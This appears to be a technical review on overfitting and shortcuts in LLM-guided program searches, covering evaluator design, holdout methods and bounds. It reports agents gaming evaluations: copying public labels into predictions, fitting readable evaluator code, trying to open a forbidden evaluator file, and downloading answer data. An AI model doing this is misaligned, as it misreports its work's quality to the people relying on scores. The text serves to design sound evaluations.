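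Making new messages takes less work than collecting them. The company can put each message into the public set twice, once with a ticket number that begins with 9 and once with another number, and count the pair as correct only if a program labels both copies correctly. S then scores 0, M 0.686 and G 0.920. Pairing doubles the computation needed for evaluation, and the edits may introduce a new shortcut, for example if every invented ticket number has six digits and every real one has five.

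The company can randomize the ticket numbers without extra messages. It should draw new numbers for every evaluation, because a long program could store fixed numbers together with their labels. Random numbers can break useful links, such as those between two messages about the same fault, but replacing each old number with the same new one throughout an evaluation preserves them.

Removing the ticket number field is the simplest repair, but it also removes any real information the field has. If staff sort 62.5% of messages first, M beats G by about two points in deployment, and a search without ticket numbers would lose that gain. Another property may also contain the same clue. Row order, for example, would still separate urgent from routine messages without the ticket numbers, so the company should repeat the audit after every repair.

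### When a program may use a regularity

Some regularities are worth exploiting. Galanti (2026) argues in the essay *Distribution-Aware Programming* that real workloads repeat and have hidden structure that a program can learn. He also co-wrote the paper by Koganti and colleagues that first appeared as *Distribution-Aware Algorithm Design with LLM Agents*. Their method deliberately fits programs to one source of problems. An LLM studies sample problems, guesses what they have in common, and writes a program that uses it. The finished program runs without the LLM.

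Koganti and colleagues tested this on 21 artificial sources of optimisation problems, using 96 problems to build each program and 500 to test it. Average solution quality was 0.971, where 1 is optimal. The programs ran about 345 times faster than Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, and about 529 times faster than a fast conventional heuristic, whose quality was 0.109 lower. *LLM Agents for Distribution-Aware Algorithmic Discovery*, an abstract on the same method, reports almost the same quality but a 195-fold speed-up over Gurobi, so the speed-up depends heavily on the setup.

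Koganti and colleagues also used problems from the PACE programming competitions, building programs on the public problems and testing them on the private ones. One task was to find a small set of points in a network such that every other point is next to one of them. The specialised program took 2.9 seconds on average, while the competition programs took 75 to 125 times as long, but its sets were about 3% larger. Much of the difference in time arises because the competition programs keep improving their answers until time runs out. Three of them were still worse than the specialised program after 10 seconds, but all three were better by 30 seconds. At equal quality, the specialised program is therefore closer to three to ten times faster.

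To measure the samples' contribution, the team ran the method with and without them on 12 of the artificial sources. Quality was almost the same either way. With samples, the programs were faster on nine sources, including 36 times faster on one, but almost three times slower on another. The regularities mainly saved time here. All the test problems came from the same source as the samples, and Koganti and colleagues warn that such programs may fail on problems from elsewhere.

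Whether a program may use a regularity depends on deployment, and the company can decide by answering four questions.

1. Does whatever creates the regularity happen before the program receives its input? The ticket-number rule fails here if staff sort messages only afterwards. The last-clause rule passes if the same software will write the formulas in deployment, but fails if another tool reorders the clauses first.
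2. Is the regularity reliable enough where the program would use it? M needs the shortcut to be right on more than 78% of unclear messages. If it is right on 90 of 100 unclear messages from the live system, the true rate is probably between 83% and 94%, which is enough.
3. Can the program notice when the regularity fails? One of Koganti and colleagues' programs colours networks so that no two connected points share a colour. It tries a learned pattern, checks every connection, and switches to a general method if the pattern does not fit. A wrong guess therefore costs only a little time. The helpdesk program has no such check, because nothing in a ticket number shows that it is misleading, so the company would have to keep testing labeled samples from the live system.
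4. Is it acceptable to use the regularity even if it holds? Comments that mention a religion may be toxic more often than average in deployment too, but a filter that relies on this will block harmless comments about that religion.

A regularity that fails the first, second or fourth question should be repaired in the public data before the search. One that fails only the third can stay if the company can monitor it.

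## Deciding what the search may see of the evaluator

After repairing its public set, the company has to decide how much of the evaluator the search may see. More information helps the LLM write a sensible program, but also makes it easier to write one that works only on the public messages. Information can reach the search through the LLM that proposes programs, which may be able to open files, and through each candidate program, which receives whatever the evaluator passes to it.

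### Five levels of exposure

| What the search can read | What it helps the search learn | What it lets the search fit |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | What staff regard as urgent | The answers to the 1,000 public messages |
| Messages without labels | Formats, typical wording, odd cases | Fields and patterns peculiar to the export |
| Evaluator code | How the score treats each kind of error | Fixed test cases and quirks of the scoring |
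| A score for each message | Where the program goes wrong | Individual difficult or mislabeled messages |
| One total score | Whether an edit helped | Anything that raises the average |

Labels are the riskiest thing to expose. An LLM that can read them can write a program that stores the text of every public message with its label and answers "routine" to anything else. This program scores 1.000 on the public set and about 0.600 on the private set. If the evaluator leaves the label in each record it passes on, a program can just return that label. Testing on the private set reveals both problems, provided its records are passed on without labels.

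Labeled examples also have a proper use, which is to show the LLM what the task is. The company can set aside another 100 labeled messages for the LLM to study and leave them out of the scoring. But these messages come from the same export, so the LLM may find the same shortcuts in them.

Messages without labels can still point to a shortcut. If the LLM notices that 40% of the ticket numbers begin with 9, it may guess that the digit matters, and a single evaluation will confirm the guess. If the messages are hidden, the LLM must think to test the first digit on its own. That may delay the discovery, but the shortcut raises the score just as much once a program uses it.

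Evaluator code contains the task definition and scoring rule, which can help with any input, and the fixed test cases, which help only with the test. Ai and colleagues make this distinction in presenting their search system, EvoTrias. The company can explain the scoring rule in the task description and keep the code private.

Even a total score reveals something about the labels. If two programs disagree on only one message, the difference between their totals shows which one labeled it correctly. These leaks add up over a long search, and the theory of reused test data gives formal bounds on how much the search can overfit as a result.

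Error messages can reveal details of the evaluator, which is easy to overlook. *AgenticEvolve* includes an audit of its own searches on hidden instances. In 120 of 131 failed evaluations, the error message gave the location of the evaluator file, although no program used it. Three analyses written during the searches were attempts to work out the hidden instances from the returned metrics, and all three failed. One run reported a reproduction of the instances, but only 1.1% of its values matched, as expected by chance.

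### How much detail to return

A search needs some feedback. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) evolved scaffolds, the code that organises an LLM's work on a task. Without scores, the candidates stayed poor, but occasional evaluation was enough to keep them improving. The paper also found that the search makes better decisions when candidates' scores are comparable. So if the company scores each program on only 200 messages to save time, it should use the same 200 for every program.

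More detailed feedback can make the search much more effective. *MoMHa* (2026), which also evolves the code around an LLM, compared three kinds of feedback on an artificial text-classification task. The best accuracy was 41.0% with scores alone and 57.0% with a full record of what happened on each example. Adding a written summary to the scores lowered it to 34.9%, perhaps because the summary didn't show which step had failed. But these are the best scores reached during the search, so part of the 16-point gain from the full record may be overfitting.

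*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) checked directly for overfitting in repairs of real software bugs. An LLM was shown a set of computer-generated tests and revised 220 repairs that had failed them. After revision, 22 passed, but 14 of those failed a second set of tests that the LLM had not seen. Giving the LLM only "pass" or "fail" as feedback reduced overfitting to the first set, but slightly fewer repairs passed the second.

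*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) tested three search systems on ten problems in computer systems and concluded that feedback should be specific enough to act on but not so detailed that the search overfits. One of them, GEPA, shows the LLM detailed records from small batches of test cases. It also builds on programs that do best on particular cases, even if their average is lower. This preserves useful specialized programs, but at the helpdesk it could also preserve a program whose only merit is matching the wrong label on a message.

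Feedback can also describe the program instead of the test cases. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) points out that one overall score leaves the LLM to work out which part of a complex program needs changing. When its search received feedback on separate components, it was faster and more consistent, and it found better programs. The helpdesk could report how many messages each rule decided and how many of those it got right, without showing any message. A ticket-number rule would look excellent in such a report, so this kind of feedback doesn't replace the audit of the public data.

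### Hiding the evaluator code

Search systems often let the LLM read the evaluator. Ai and colleagues inspected the released code of four systems and found that none prevented it. AdaEvolve and EvoX put the evaluator's code into some prompts, and CORAL invites its agents to read it. OpenEvolve does not send the code to the LLM in its usual setup, but does nothing to stop the LLM from reading it.

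Ai and colleagues then measured the effect of this access on a signal-processing task. The program receives a noisy signal and returns a cleaner one, and its score combines five qualities, including smoothness and closeness to the true signal. The original evaluator contains only five signals, each from a different family, such as steps or random walks. Each signal also has a different length, so a program can identify the family from the length alone. The window size, a setting passed to the program, is always 20.

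The experiment compared three systems. CORAL-1 uses one coding agent that directs its own search, CORAL-4 uses four, and EvoTrias uses separate software to direct the agents. Each system ran three times with the evaluator readable and three times with it hidden. Ai and colleagues scored the final programs on the original signals and on two new sets.

- The same-family set had 25 new signals from the original five families, with the same type of noise and the same window size.
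- The shifted set had 20 signals from ten families, five of them new. It also had other types of noise and window sizes from 9 to 67, and the length no longer identified the family.

The table gives the mean scores.

| System | Evaluator | Original | Same families | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL-1 | Readable | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL-1 | Hidden | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL-4 | Readable | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
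| CORAL-4 | Hidden | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Readable | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | Hidden | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

On average, a readable evaluator raised the original score by 0.093, the same-family score by 0.052 and the shifted score by only 0.009. A little under half of the advantage disappeared on new signals of the same kind, which suggests that the programs had fitted the five original signals. Most of the rest disappeared when the families, noise and window sizes changed. A private set from the same source would not have revealed this second loss.

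The readable version of EvoTrias led the hidden version by 0.803 to 0.733 on the original signals but trailed by 0.721 to 0.741 on the shifted ones. The readable version of CORAL-4 also led on the original signals but trailed by 0.020 on the shifted ones. CORAL-1 kept a gain of 0.066, perhaps because it was the weakest system with the evaluator hidden and had the most to learn from the scoring rule. The hidden versions of CORAL-4 and EvoTrias scored slightly better on the shifted signals than on the originals, so the shifted signals were not simply harder.

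Two programs show how this can happen. CORAL-1, run with a readable evaluator, produced a program that recognised the five kinds of signal, applied a separately tuned method to each and adjusted its output to suit one term of the score. Its score fell from 0.809 on the original signals to 0.688 on the shifted ones. EvoTrias, run with a hidden evaluator, produced a program that estimated the noise in each signal and used one method for all of them. Its score rose from 0.719 to 0.730. Ai and colleagues chose these programs as illustrations, and the programs come from different systems, so comparing them does not measure the effect of exposing the evaluator.

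The reversal is uncertain because each setting had only three runs. The paper's table gives no spread, but Ai and colleagues report another three EvoTrias runs with a hidden evaluator and the same stated settings. The mean of those runs on the original signals was 0.760, compared with 0.733 for the first three. This difference of 0.027 between nominally identical groups is larger than the 0.020 by which the hidden version won on the shifted signals. There is better evidence that the advantage shrank, because this happened in all three systems.

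The design also favours the hidden evaluator in some ways. In the readable setting, the prompts encouraged the agents to study the evaluator, so the results combine the effects of access and encouragement. Ai and colleagues propose the protected design and also built the shifted set to break regularities they knew about. EvoTrias had only 50 proposals per run, and a longer search might find the same regularities from scores alone.

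More repeated runs would help. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) uses ten random seeds per setting and separate held-out data in its experiment on feedback. It also cites an audit of 27 self-improving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which reported how much repeated runs varied on a sealed test set.

Hiding the evaluator's code does not necessarily hide the scoring rule. In one EvoTrias run with a hidden evaluator, the LLM's notes contained the exact formula for smoothness, 1/(1 + c/20), where c is the number of times the output changes direction. The LLM also noted that smoothness mattered most to the score. EvoTrias publishes what its metrics mean and returns their values after each evaluation, which gives the LLM much of the useful information in the code without revealing the test signals.

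Ai and colleagues repeated the comparison on circle packing, where the task is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Making the evaluator readable changed the score by less than 1%. The task has only one instance, so the search only has to do well on that instance, as in the Hash Code contests. A readable evaluator also had little room to raise the score, because EvoTrias averaged 2.6348 with a hidden one and the published reference is 2.635.

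### When the labels are in the workspace

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that can read the public labels. An agent writes a machine-learning program, a simulated user reports its public score and asks for a higher one, and the agent revises the program. This search repeatedly revises one program instead of keeping a large store of them, but the public score guides it in the same way.

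The preliminary study used census records, with 600 training examples, 200 public examples and 200 private ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each made five runs of up to ten rounds. The prompt mentioned that the public file contained the labels and did not forbid their use. In all ten runs, the agent used the public labels as a shortcut. GPT-5.4 first did so in round 1.4 on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 in round 3.6.

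Every run reached 100% on the public examples, while mean private accuracy stayed near 81%. The public score could therefore no longer rank the ten programs.

For a larger study, Chen and colleagues built AgentPressureBench from 34 machine-learning tasks, most of them from the competition site Kaggle. Ten use tables, 12 use text and 12 use images. They tested 13 LLMs as agents, with three runs per task and up to 30 rounds per run, for a total of 1,326 runs. The agents used the public labels improperly in 403 runs, or 30%. This happened on every task and with every LLM except Llama 3.3 70B. The paper's conclusion gives 462 runs, but 403 better fits the rates reported for each model family.

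Agents copied the labels into their predictions in 53% of the rounds with improper use and trained on them in 47%, with some rounds including both. GPT models mainly copied the labels, while Claude models mainly trained on them. Copying makes the public score meaningless. Training on the labels also inflates the score, because the program has already seen the answers, but the program may still contain a working model.

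An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, decided which rounds were improper. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 197 of 214 rounds, and 15 of its 17 errors were improper rounds it had missed, so the true number of improper runs may be higher. What counts as improper is less clear, because the preliminary study allowed agents to tune a program's settings on the public labels, while the larger study listed such tuning as improper.

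More capable agents misused the labels more often. Chen and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the LLMs' private scores and how often each misused the labels. It was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after all 30. The sample included only 13 LLMs from four families, so differences between the families may account for much of the correlation. At the top, GPT-5.4 misused the labels in 97.1% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 64.7%, according to Chen and colleagues' project page.

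The simulated user's tone also mattered. Chen and colleagues tested this on three tasks with four agents, running each combination once, for 12 runs per tone. The friendliest user praised each improvement and politely asked for another, while the user in the "high" setting demanded a clear jump in the score.

| Pressure | Improper use by round 5 | Mean round of first improper use |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 of 12 runs | 19.67 |
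| Medium | 7 of 12 runs | 8.17 |
| High | 9 of 12 runs | 4.08 |
| Very high, with insults | 5 of 12 runs | 12.17 |

Improper use began earlier as pressure rose to the high setting, but insults partly reversed this trend. Private performance was best at low pressure and worst with insults. The main study used the high setting throughout, so its 30% figure may be too high for a politer user. In an automated search, the company writes the prompt sent with each score, so it can avoid demanding a higher number every time.

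### Instructions and access controls

The easiest precaution is to tell the agent not to use the labels. Chen and colleagues tested two instructions on the same three tasks and four agents, again with one run per combination and high pressure.

- With the default prompt, all 12 runs used the labels improperly.
- When the prompt described the public data as a held-out test set and asked the agent to treat the labels accordingly, 9 of 12 runs did.
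- When it explicitly prohibited using the labels for training, tuning, calibration or prediction, 1 of 12 runs did.

The last result is the paper's drop from 100% to 8.3%, or one run in 12. The improvement is too large to be due to chance, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to more than a third. The three tasks also cannot represent all 34, and similar instructions have failed in searches for GPU kernels.

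On a task of rewriting Russian text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the labels under the default prompt and scored 1.00 on the public test set and 0.97 on the private one. When the prompt explicitly prohibited this, the model first proposed the same shortcut, then reread the instruction and dropped it. Both scores were then 0.97, so the prohibition corrected the public score without changing private accuracy.

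The milder wording was less effective with Claude Opus 4.6 on a task of finding characters in old Japanese documents. The agent decided not to train on the labels but still copied them into its answers. Its public score stayed at 1.00, and its private score was 0.01. The company therefore has to name every use it wants to prohibit.

Ai and colleagues use the prompt to prohibit agents from opening the evaluator file, and they add two technical barriers. Where possible, EvoTrias runs the evaluator as a separate service that accepts a program and returns only whether it is valid, its score and some summary metrics. It also checks each command an agent issues and blocks any attempt to read the evaluator's code. In one circle-packing run, this check stopped an agent that tried to open the evaluator file despite the prohibition.

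The company can set up its own evaluator similarly. The service should remove the label from each message before passing it to the candidate program, run the program where it cannot open other files, and return the accuracy with a short, fixed set of error messages. If staff want to show the LLM particular mistakes, they can take them from the 100 study messages instead of the public set.

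## Reusing scores and choosing the final program

A search can overfit to the test messages even if the scoring service returns only an accuracy, because the highest score among many programs is usually higher than that program's true accuracy. This inflation grows when the search builds later programs from earlier winners. The effect on the final choice depends on how many messages the company has and how often it has used them.

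### Selection by luck

Suppose a search produces 100 programs, each of which would label 80% of all helpdesk messages correctly, and the evaluator scores them on 200 messages. The standard error of one score, its typical distance from the true value, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028

If the programs make their mistakes independently, the highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the best program should score about 0.87. Its score falls back to 0.80 on fresh messages because it beat the other 99 only by luck.

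The expected best score depends on the number of programs and the number of messages.

| Programs, all with true accuracy 0.80 | 200 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Testing a hundred times as many programs on 200 messages increases the inflation by only about three points, but using five times as many messages cuts it by more than half.

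Luck can also keep a better program from ranking first. If one program with a true accuracy of 0.84 is added to the 100, it will usually score close to 0.84 on 200 messages. But the luckiest of the others will score about 0.87, so the better program will rank first only about one time in six. On 2,000 messages, it would rank first more than nine times in ten.

Programs from one search are seldom independent, and this reduces the inflation. A message that all the programs get right raises all their scores equally, so it can't put one of them ahead. Two independent programs with an accuracy of 0.80 give different answers on 32% of messages, but a program and an edited copy of it may differ on only 8%. If every pair among the 100 programs differs on 8%, the correlation between any two scores is 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 0.75. The inflation then shrinks by a factor of √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5, from about 7 points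 to 3.5.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) found this dependence among the 50 leading entries in a contest to predict photo quality. When they rescored the entries on random halves of the private data, the scores tended to rise or fall together. They attribute this to related classifiers failing on roughly the same pictures.

### How reuse adds to the luck

The 100 programs in the example existed before anyone scored them. A real search uses the scores to choose which programs come next, so small effects of luck can accumulate. *GeNeX*, a method for training groups of neural networks, has this problem when it builds a group step by step. According to *GeNeX* (2026), each choice exploits random fluctuations in the same validation data, so the bias grows with the number of choices.

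Blum and Hardt constructed an extreme case, which they call the boosting attack. The attacker knows nothing about the task and sees only scores.

1. Submit many lists of random yes-or-no labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, take the majority vote of the lists that remain.

Each remaining list is, purely by luck, slightly better than chance on the scored items, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 random lists and 1,000 messages, the best single list would score about 0.55 and the vote about 0.71, although both have a true accuracy of 0.50. The inflation from picking the best of *k* fixed programs on *n* items grows like √(log *k* / *n*), while the inflation from the attack grows like √(*k* / *n*).

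Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the score. The vote appeared to improve on those 4,000 but stayed at chance on the other 8,000. Rounding the scores is a weak defence, since the attack still works in theory even with rounding steps as large as 1/√n, or about three percentage points for 1,000 messages.

A program search may combine lucky edits, such as the rule about Tuesdays, in a similar way, even though it isn't designed to. The resulting score will usually be much less inflated than the attack's, because most edits also have to make some sense as code.

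### The reusable holdout

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to consult held-back data many times without revealing much about them. The algorithm, Thresholdout, needs two sets of data from the same source. The company could split its public set into 500 open messages and 500 guarded ones, then proceed as follows.

1. Choose a tolerance, say 0.03, and a limit on the number of corrections.
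2. Score each new program on both halves.
3. If the two accuracies differ by less than the tolerance, return the accuracy on the open half. The algorithm adds some random noise to this comparison.
4. If they differ by more, return the accuracy on the guarded half with random noise added, and count one correction.
5. Stop using the guarded half when the corrections run out.

A program that scores 0.90 on the open half and 0.89 on the guarded half would normally get the reply 0.90, which reveals only that the two scores roughly agree. A program that has overfitted the open messages and scores 0.95 and 0.88 would get a reply near 0.88, so overfitting does not raise the reply. The noise makes it hard to work out how any single guarded message affected the reply.

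Even with this protection, scores on the open half can be inflated by up to roughly the tolerance, and the added noise makes small real improvements harder to see. The company also has to choose the tolerance, noise and number of corrections to suit the size of its data. With only 500 guarded messages, noise strong enough for a useful guarantee may hide most of the differences the company cares about.

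### The Ladder

Earlier theoretical work had shown that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer an unlimited number of questions that depend on previous answers. Blum and Hardt set an easier goal, an accurate score for the best entry so far, which is all a contest needs. Their algorithm, the Ladder, therefore gives no new information about an entry unless the entry clearly beats the current best. They describe it in terms of error, but it works the same way with accuracy.

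1. Choose a step size, say 0.01, and record the best accuracy released so far.
2. Score the new program.
3. If its accuracy exceeds the record by more than one step, round it to the nearest step, release it and make it the new record.
4. Otherwise, return the old record.

If the record is 0.85, a program that scores 0.857 gets the reply 0.85. One that scores 0.864 gets the reply 0.86, and the next program then has to score more than 0.87.

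With a step of 0.01, the record can rise at most about 100 times. Every other reply repeats a number the search already has, so even a long search has relatively few possible sequences of replies. Using this fact, Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the released record grows at most like (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) for *k* programs and *n* items. They also prove that no method can do better than √(log k / n) in the worst case.

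The guarantee is weak for small data sets. With 1,000 messages, 1,000 programs and the best step size, the formula gives a margin of about 0.36 at 95% confidence. The Ladder did much better in the simulated attack, where its error was no larger than expected from scoring the same number of random lists.

A fixed step can be awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its own step. It compares the new program with the current best on each item and releases the score only if the gain exceeds one standard error of the difference. Suppose a new program gains 10 messages out of 1,000, or 0.010. If the two programs disagree on 40 messages, the standard error is about 0.006, so the score is released. If they disagree on 200, the standard error is about 0.014, and the same gain is too small. This test is a rule of thumb, because it doesn't adjust for how many programs the search has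 already tried or how their scores shaped the new one.

On 1,785 real entries to the photo contest, this version produced almost the same ranking as the usual scoring. Those entries had shown little overfitting, so the test shows only that the Ladder did no harm there. The evidence that it can prevent overfitting comes from the simulated attack.

The Ladder also weakens if one participant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel islands in a program search could create the same problem if each had its own Ladder and they exchanged programs. The company should keep one record for the whole search.

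The Ladder suits searches that keep improving a single best program, because it doesn't show how programs below the best score so far compare. This is a more basic difficulty for the many searches that rank a large store of programs and build on several of them.

### Counting what the feedback reveals

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) gives a bound that applies however a search chooses its programs. The bound depends on the amount of feedback, measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer is one bit, and a score with 1,024 possible values is ten bits.

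Suppose the evaluator uses N instances drawn independently from one population, scores lie in a range of width B, and the search receives k bits in total. Let

r = B × √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

Then, with probability at least 1 − β, no program in the search has a measured score more than r above its true average score.

The proof counts the programs that a search with yes-or-no feedback could propose. The first program can't depend on the data. The second has two possible forms, one for each answer, the third has four, and so on. After k answers, there are at most 2^(k+1) possible programs, including the first. Because they could all be listed before drawing any evaluation data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits each one's probability of an inflation greater than r to exp(−2Nr²/B²). Adding these probabilities for the whole list covers every path the search might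 take, and setting the total equal to β gives the formula.

Gallego works through a search with ten rounds, one bit of feedback per round and three evaluation configurations. At 95% confidence, the bound r on how much a score can be inflated is about 1.33B. This bound is uninformative because inflation can never exceed B, the whole range of scores. Certifying the score to within 0.1B would require about 530 configurations. Gallego's own experiments with GPU kernels returned a detailed measurement for each configuration, or about 1,920 bits over ten rounds. With that much feedback, the same precision would require about 67,000 configurations.

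With 1,000 public messages, the helpdesk would get these margins from the formula:

| Feedback during the search | Margin r, where accuracy runs from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 50 yes-or-no answers | 0.14 |
| 1,000 yes-or-no answers | 0.59 |
| 1,000 accuracies of about ten bits each | 1.86, so no guarantee |

For 1,000 programs, the Ladder's margin is 0.36, compared with 0.59 from Gallego's formula. The Ladder's margin is smaller because nearly all of its replies repeat the best score so far, whereas Gallego's formula has to allow for every possible sequence of yes and no answers.

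These margins cover even a search designed to overfit as much as possible, so they do not predict how much a normal search will overfit. But Gallego shows that the growth rate of √(k / N) can't be improved in general. The proof uses programs that recognise 12 equally common kinds of instance and do well on some kinds and badly on others. Each comparison of two programs shows which of two kinds appears more often in the evaluation data. After six comparisons on 48 instances, a program can do well on the more frequent kind in every pair and badly on the other. Its true average score is no higher than before, but its measured score rises by at least 3 points out of 100 on average, and by about 14 in simulation.

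Data the search has never used give much tighter margins. If the company finalizes its program before scoring it once on 500 private messages, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.055 at the same confidence.

These guarantees all assume one fixed population, so they don't protect against a shortcut that holds throughout the export but fails in deployment. For the ticket-number program S, the reusable holdout would show perfect agreement between the open and guarded halves. The Ladder would immediately accept the change from G to M, because a gain of 66 messages is more than eight standard errors.

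### Separate data for search and selection

Published searches differ widely in how well their validation scores predict test results. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) compares how well LLMs improve AI systems over repeated attempts. GPT-6-Astra had the highest validation score on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, but scored only 13.5% on the test set, compared with 22.4% for Kimi-K3. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) found that validation scores were only 72.2% accurate at predicting test performance. It attributes the errors to both overfitting and distribution shift, but the 72.2% figure does not separate their effects.

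By contrast, *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) found little overfitting when it searched for good machine-learning models and settings. Validation results were slightly better than test results for nearly every method, by similar amounts, so either would have led to the same main conclusions. The paper suggests that the limited search space stopped further progress. A search that can write arbitrary code has many more ways to fit its evaluation data.

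AIRA2, a research agent from Meta, uses several LLM agents in parallel to evolve programs that train machine-learning models for past Kaggle competitions. It keeps search and selection separate through a four-part procedure, which Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) call Hidden Consistent Evaluation in *AIRA2*.

1. Before the search, randomly divide the labeled training data once. The agents receive 80% with labels. Another 10% is for scoring during the search, and the last 10% is for choosing the final program.
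2. Hide the labels of both 10% parts from the agents.
3. Run each submitted program in a separate container, score it there, and return only its score on the search part.
4. When the search ends, pick the program with the best score on the selection part, and submit its predictions for the competition's test set.

The search part corresponds to the public set in the helpdesk example, the selection part to the selection set, and the competition's test set to the private set. This arrangement leaves programs with less training data, because they never train on the 20% that AIRA2 holds back. A helpdesk program made of written rules would not have this disadvantage.

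Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 competitions, with three runs per competition. They report its percentile rank, which is 100 for first place and 0 for last. They then removed or reduced one component at a time.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
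| Single LLM calls instead of agents | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| No evolution, each program written from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| No Hidden Consistent Evaluation | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The standard errors are between 3.4 and 4.3 points. According to these figures, removing the evaluation procedure lowered performance by 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72. The paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4, but the conclusion is the same. The drop after 72 hours was larger than for any other change, including removing seven of the eight GPUs.

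### Overfitting or noisy evaluation?

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, raised the problem that this procedure is meant to solve. It compared ways of searching for programs that win Kaggle medals, and its best combination raised the medal rate on one set of competitions from 39.6% to 47.7%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that the study also found that medal rates would rise by 9 to 13 percentage points if the system chose each final program by its test score instead of its validation score. Improving the final choice therefore seemed to offer at least as large a gain as improving the search.

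The comparison shows that choosing by validation score often missed the program with the best test score. It does not show that the search had overfitted, because choosing by test score also benefits from luck. In the example with 100 equally good programs, choosing on the public set gives an average test accuracy of 0.80, while choosing on a test set of 200 messages gives 0.87. Luck alone produces this seven-point gap, so no better selection rule could close it. The figure of 9 to 13 points is therefore an upper limit on the gain from perfect selection, and the real gain may be much smaller.

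Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the overfitting reported in earlier work was mostly noise in the evaluation. In those systems, each agent split the data itself and reported a validation score it had computed itself. A program could get a high score from an easy split and stay at the top long after better programs had appeared.

A programming mistake can do even more damage. In one competition, an agent's code stored the correct answers as text but set the scoring function to use numbers. The function then returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, for any predictions. A search that trusted this result would keep an ordinary program as its winner, because no later program could score better. The program's score would be false even though it had not memorised anything.

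The best evidence for the paper's conclusion comes from runs with the new procedure. Test performance kept rising even when Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose the final program on the search part, whose scores had guided the search. Choosing on the untouched selection part made little difference. If the search had overfitted badly, choosing on the untouched part should have produced clearly better programs. The gap between the chosen program and the one with the highest test score was about 4 points after 24 hours and slightly less after 72, and some of it must again be luck.

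This is good evidence that AIRA2 overfits little under its own procedure, but weaker evidence about why earlier systems got worse. The version without the procedure differs from the full system in several ways at once. Its agents can see the validation labels, create their own splits and compute their own scores, and it has no separate data for choosing the final program. Hiding the labels would also remove real overfitting, so the improvement fits either explanation. An experiment could separate the two by keeping the splits and scoring code fixed but leaving the labels visible, or by hiding the labels but changing the split for every program.

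The decline is also small in the published averages. Without the procedure, the percentile rank fell from 56.8 to 56.3 between 24 and 72 hours, well within the margin of error, while the medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. It is safer to say that the search stopped improving over that period.

The result may not carry over to longer searches or smaller evaluation sets. A system that trains a model for every candidate program tests far fewer candidates than one that tests short heuristics, so it has fewer chances to select one that scored well by luck. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that real overfitting may appear when agents have more computing power.

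Hiding the labels also gives no protection if the agent can find the answers elsewhere. AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 of 20 tasks in another benchmark, AIRS-Bench, but a manual audit found problems with five of the 11. On a set of finance questions, the agent downloaded the original data from the internet and built a table of the answers, which gave it a perfect score. A separate selection set would not catch this if the download also contained that set's answers.

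### When more evaluation data help

If noise is the main problem, more data should help more than a cleverer search. *EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) tested this with an LLM-guided search for programs that rank hotels on a travel site. The paper measured quality with NDCG@10, which is 1 when the most relevant hotels are at the top of the list. The search chose its winners on a small selection fold, and the paper then rescored them on about 60,000 held-out user searches.

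In the first campaign, the search could change only the formula that guides the ranking model's training. Scores on the selection fold rose steadily, but the final programs gained only 0.0004 to 0.0014 on the held-out data. The best evolved formula beat its starting point by 0.0002, which could easily be chance. Random changes with the same budget did as well or better, and ordinary tuning of a standard model beat them all.

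This happened because the possible gains were small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Single components of the formula changed the score by 0.0005 to 0.008, mostly by less than 0.005, while the uncertainty in a score on the selection fold was ±0.007 to ±0.009. The search was therefore selecting mainly by luck, as in the example with 100 equal programs.

Of the remedies Patel and Patel tried, only increasing the validation data from 1,600 user searches to 6,000 changed how much of the gain carried over to held-out data. Expert advice in the prompt made the search faster, and detailed feedback had no measurable effect. The larger validation set halved the noise, as expected with nearly four times as much data, and tripled the gain that carried over. That gain was still small, since even three times the largest held-out gain from the original runs would be only 0.0042.

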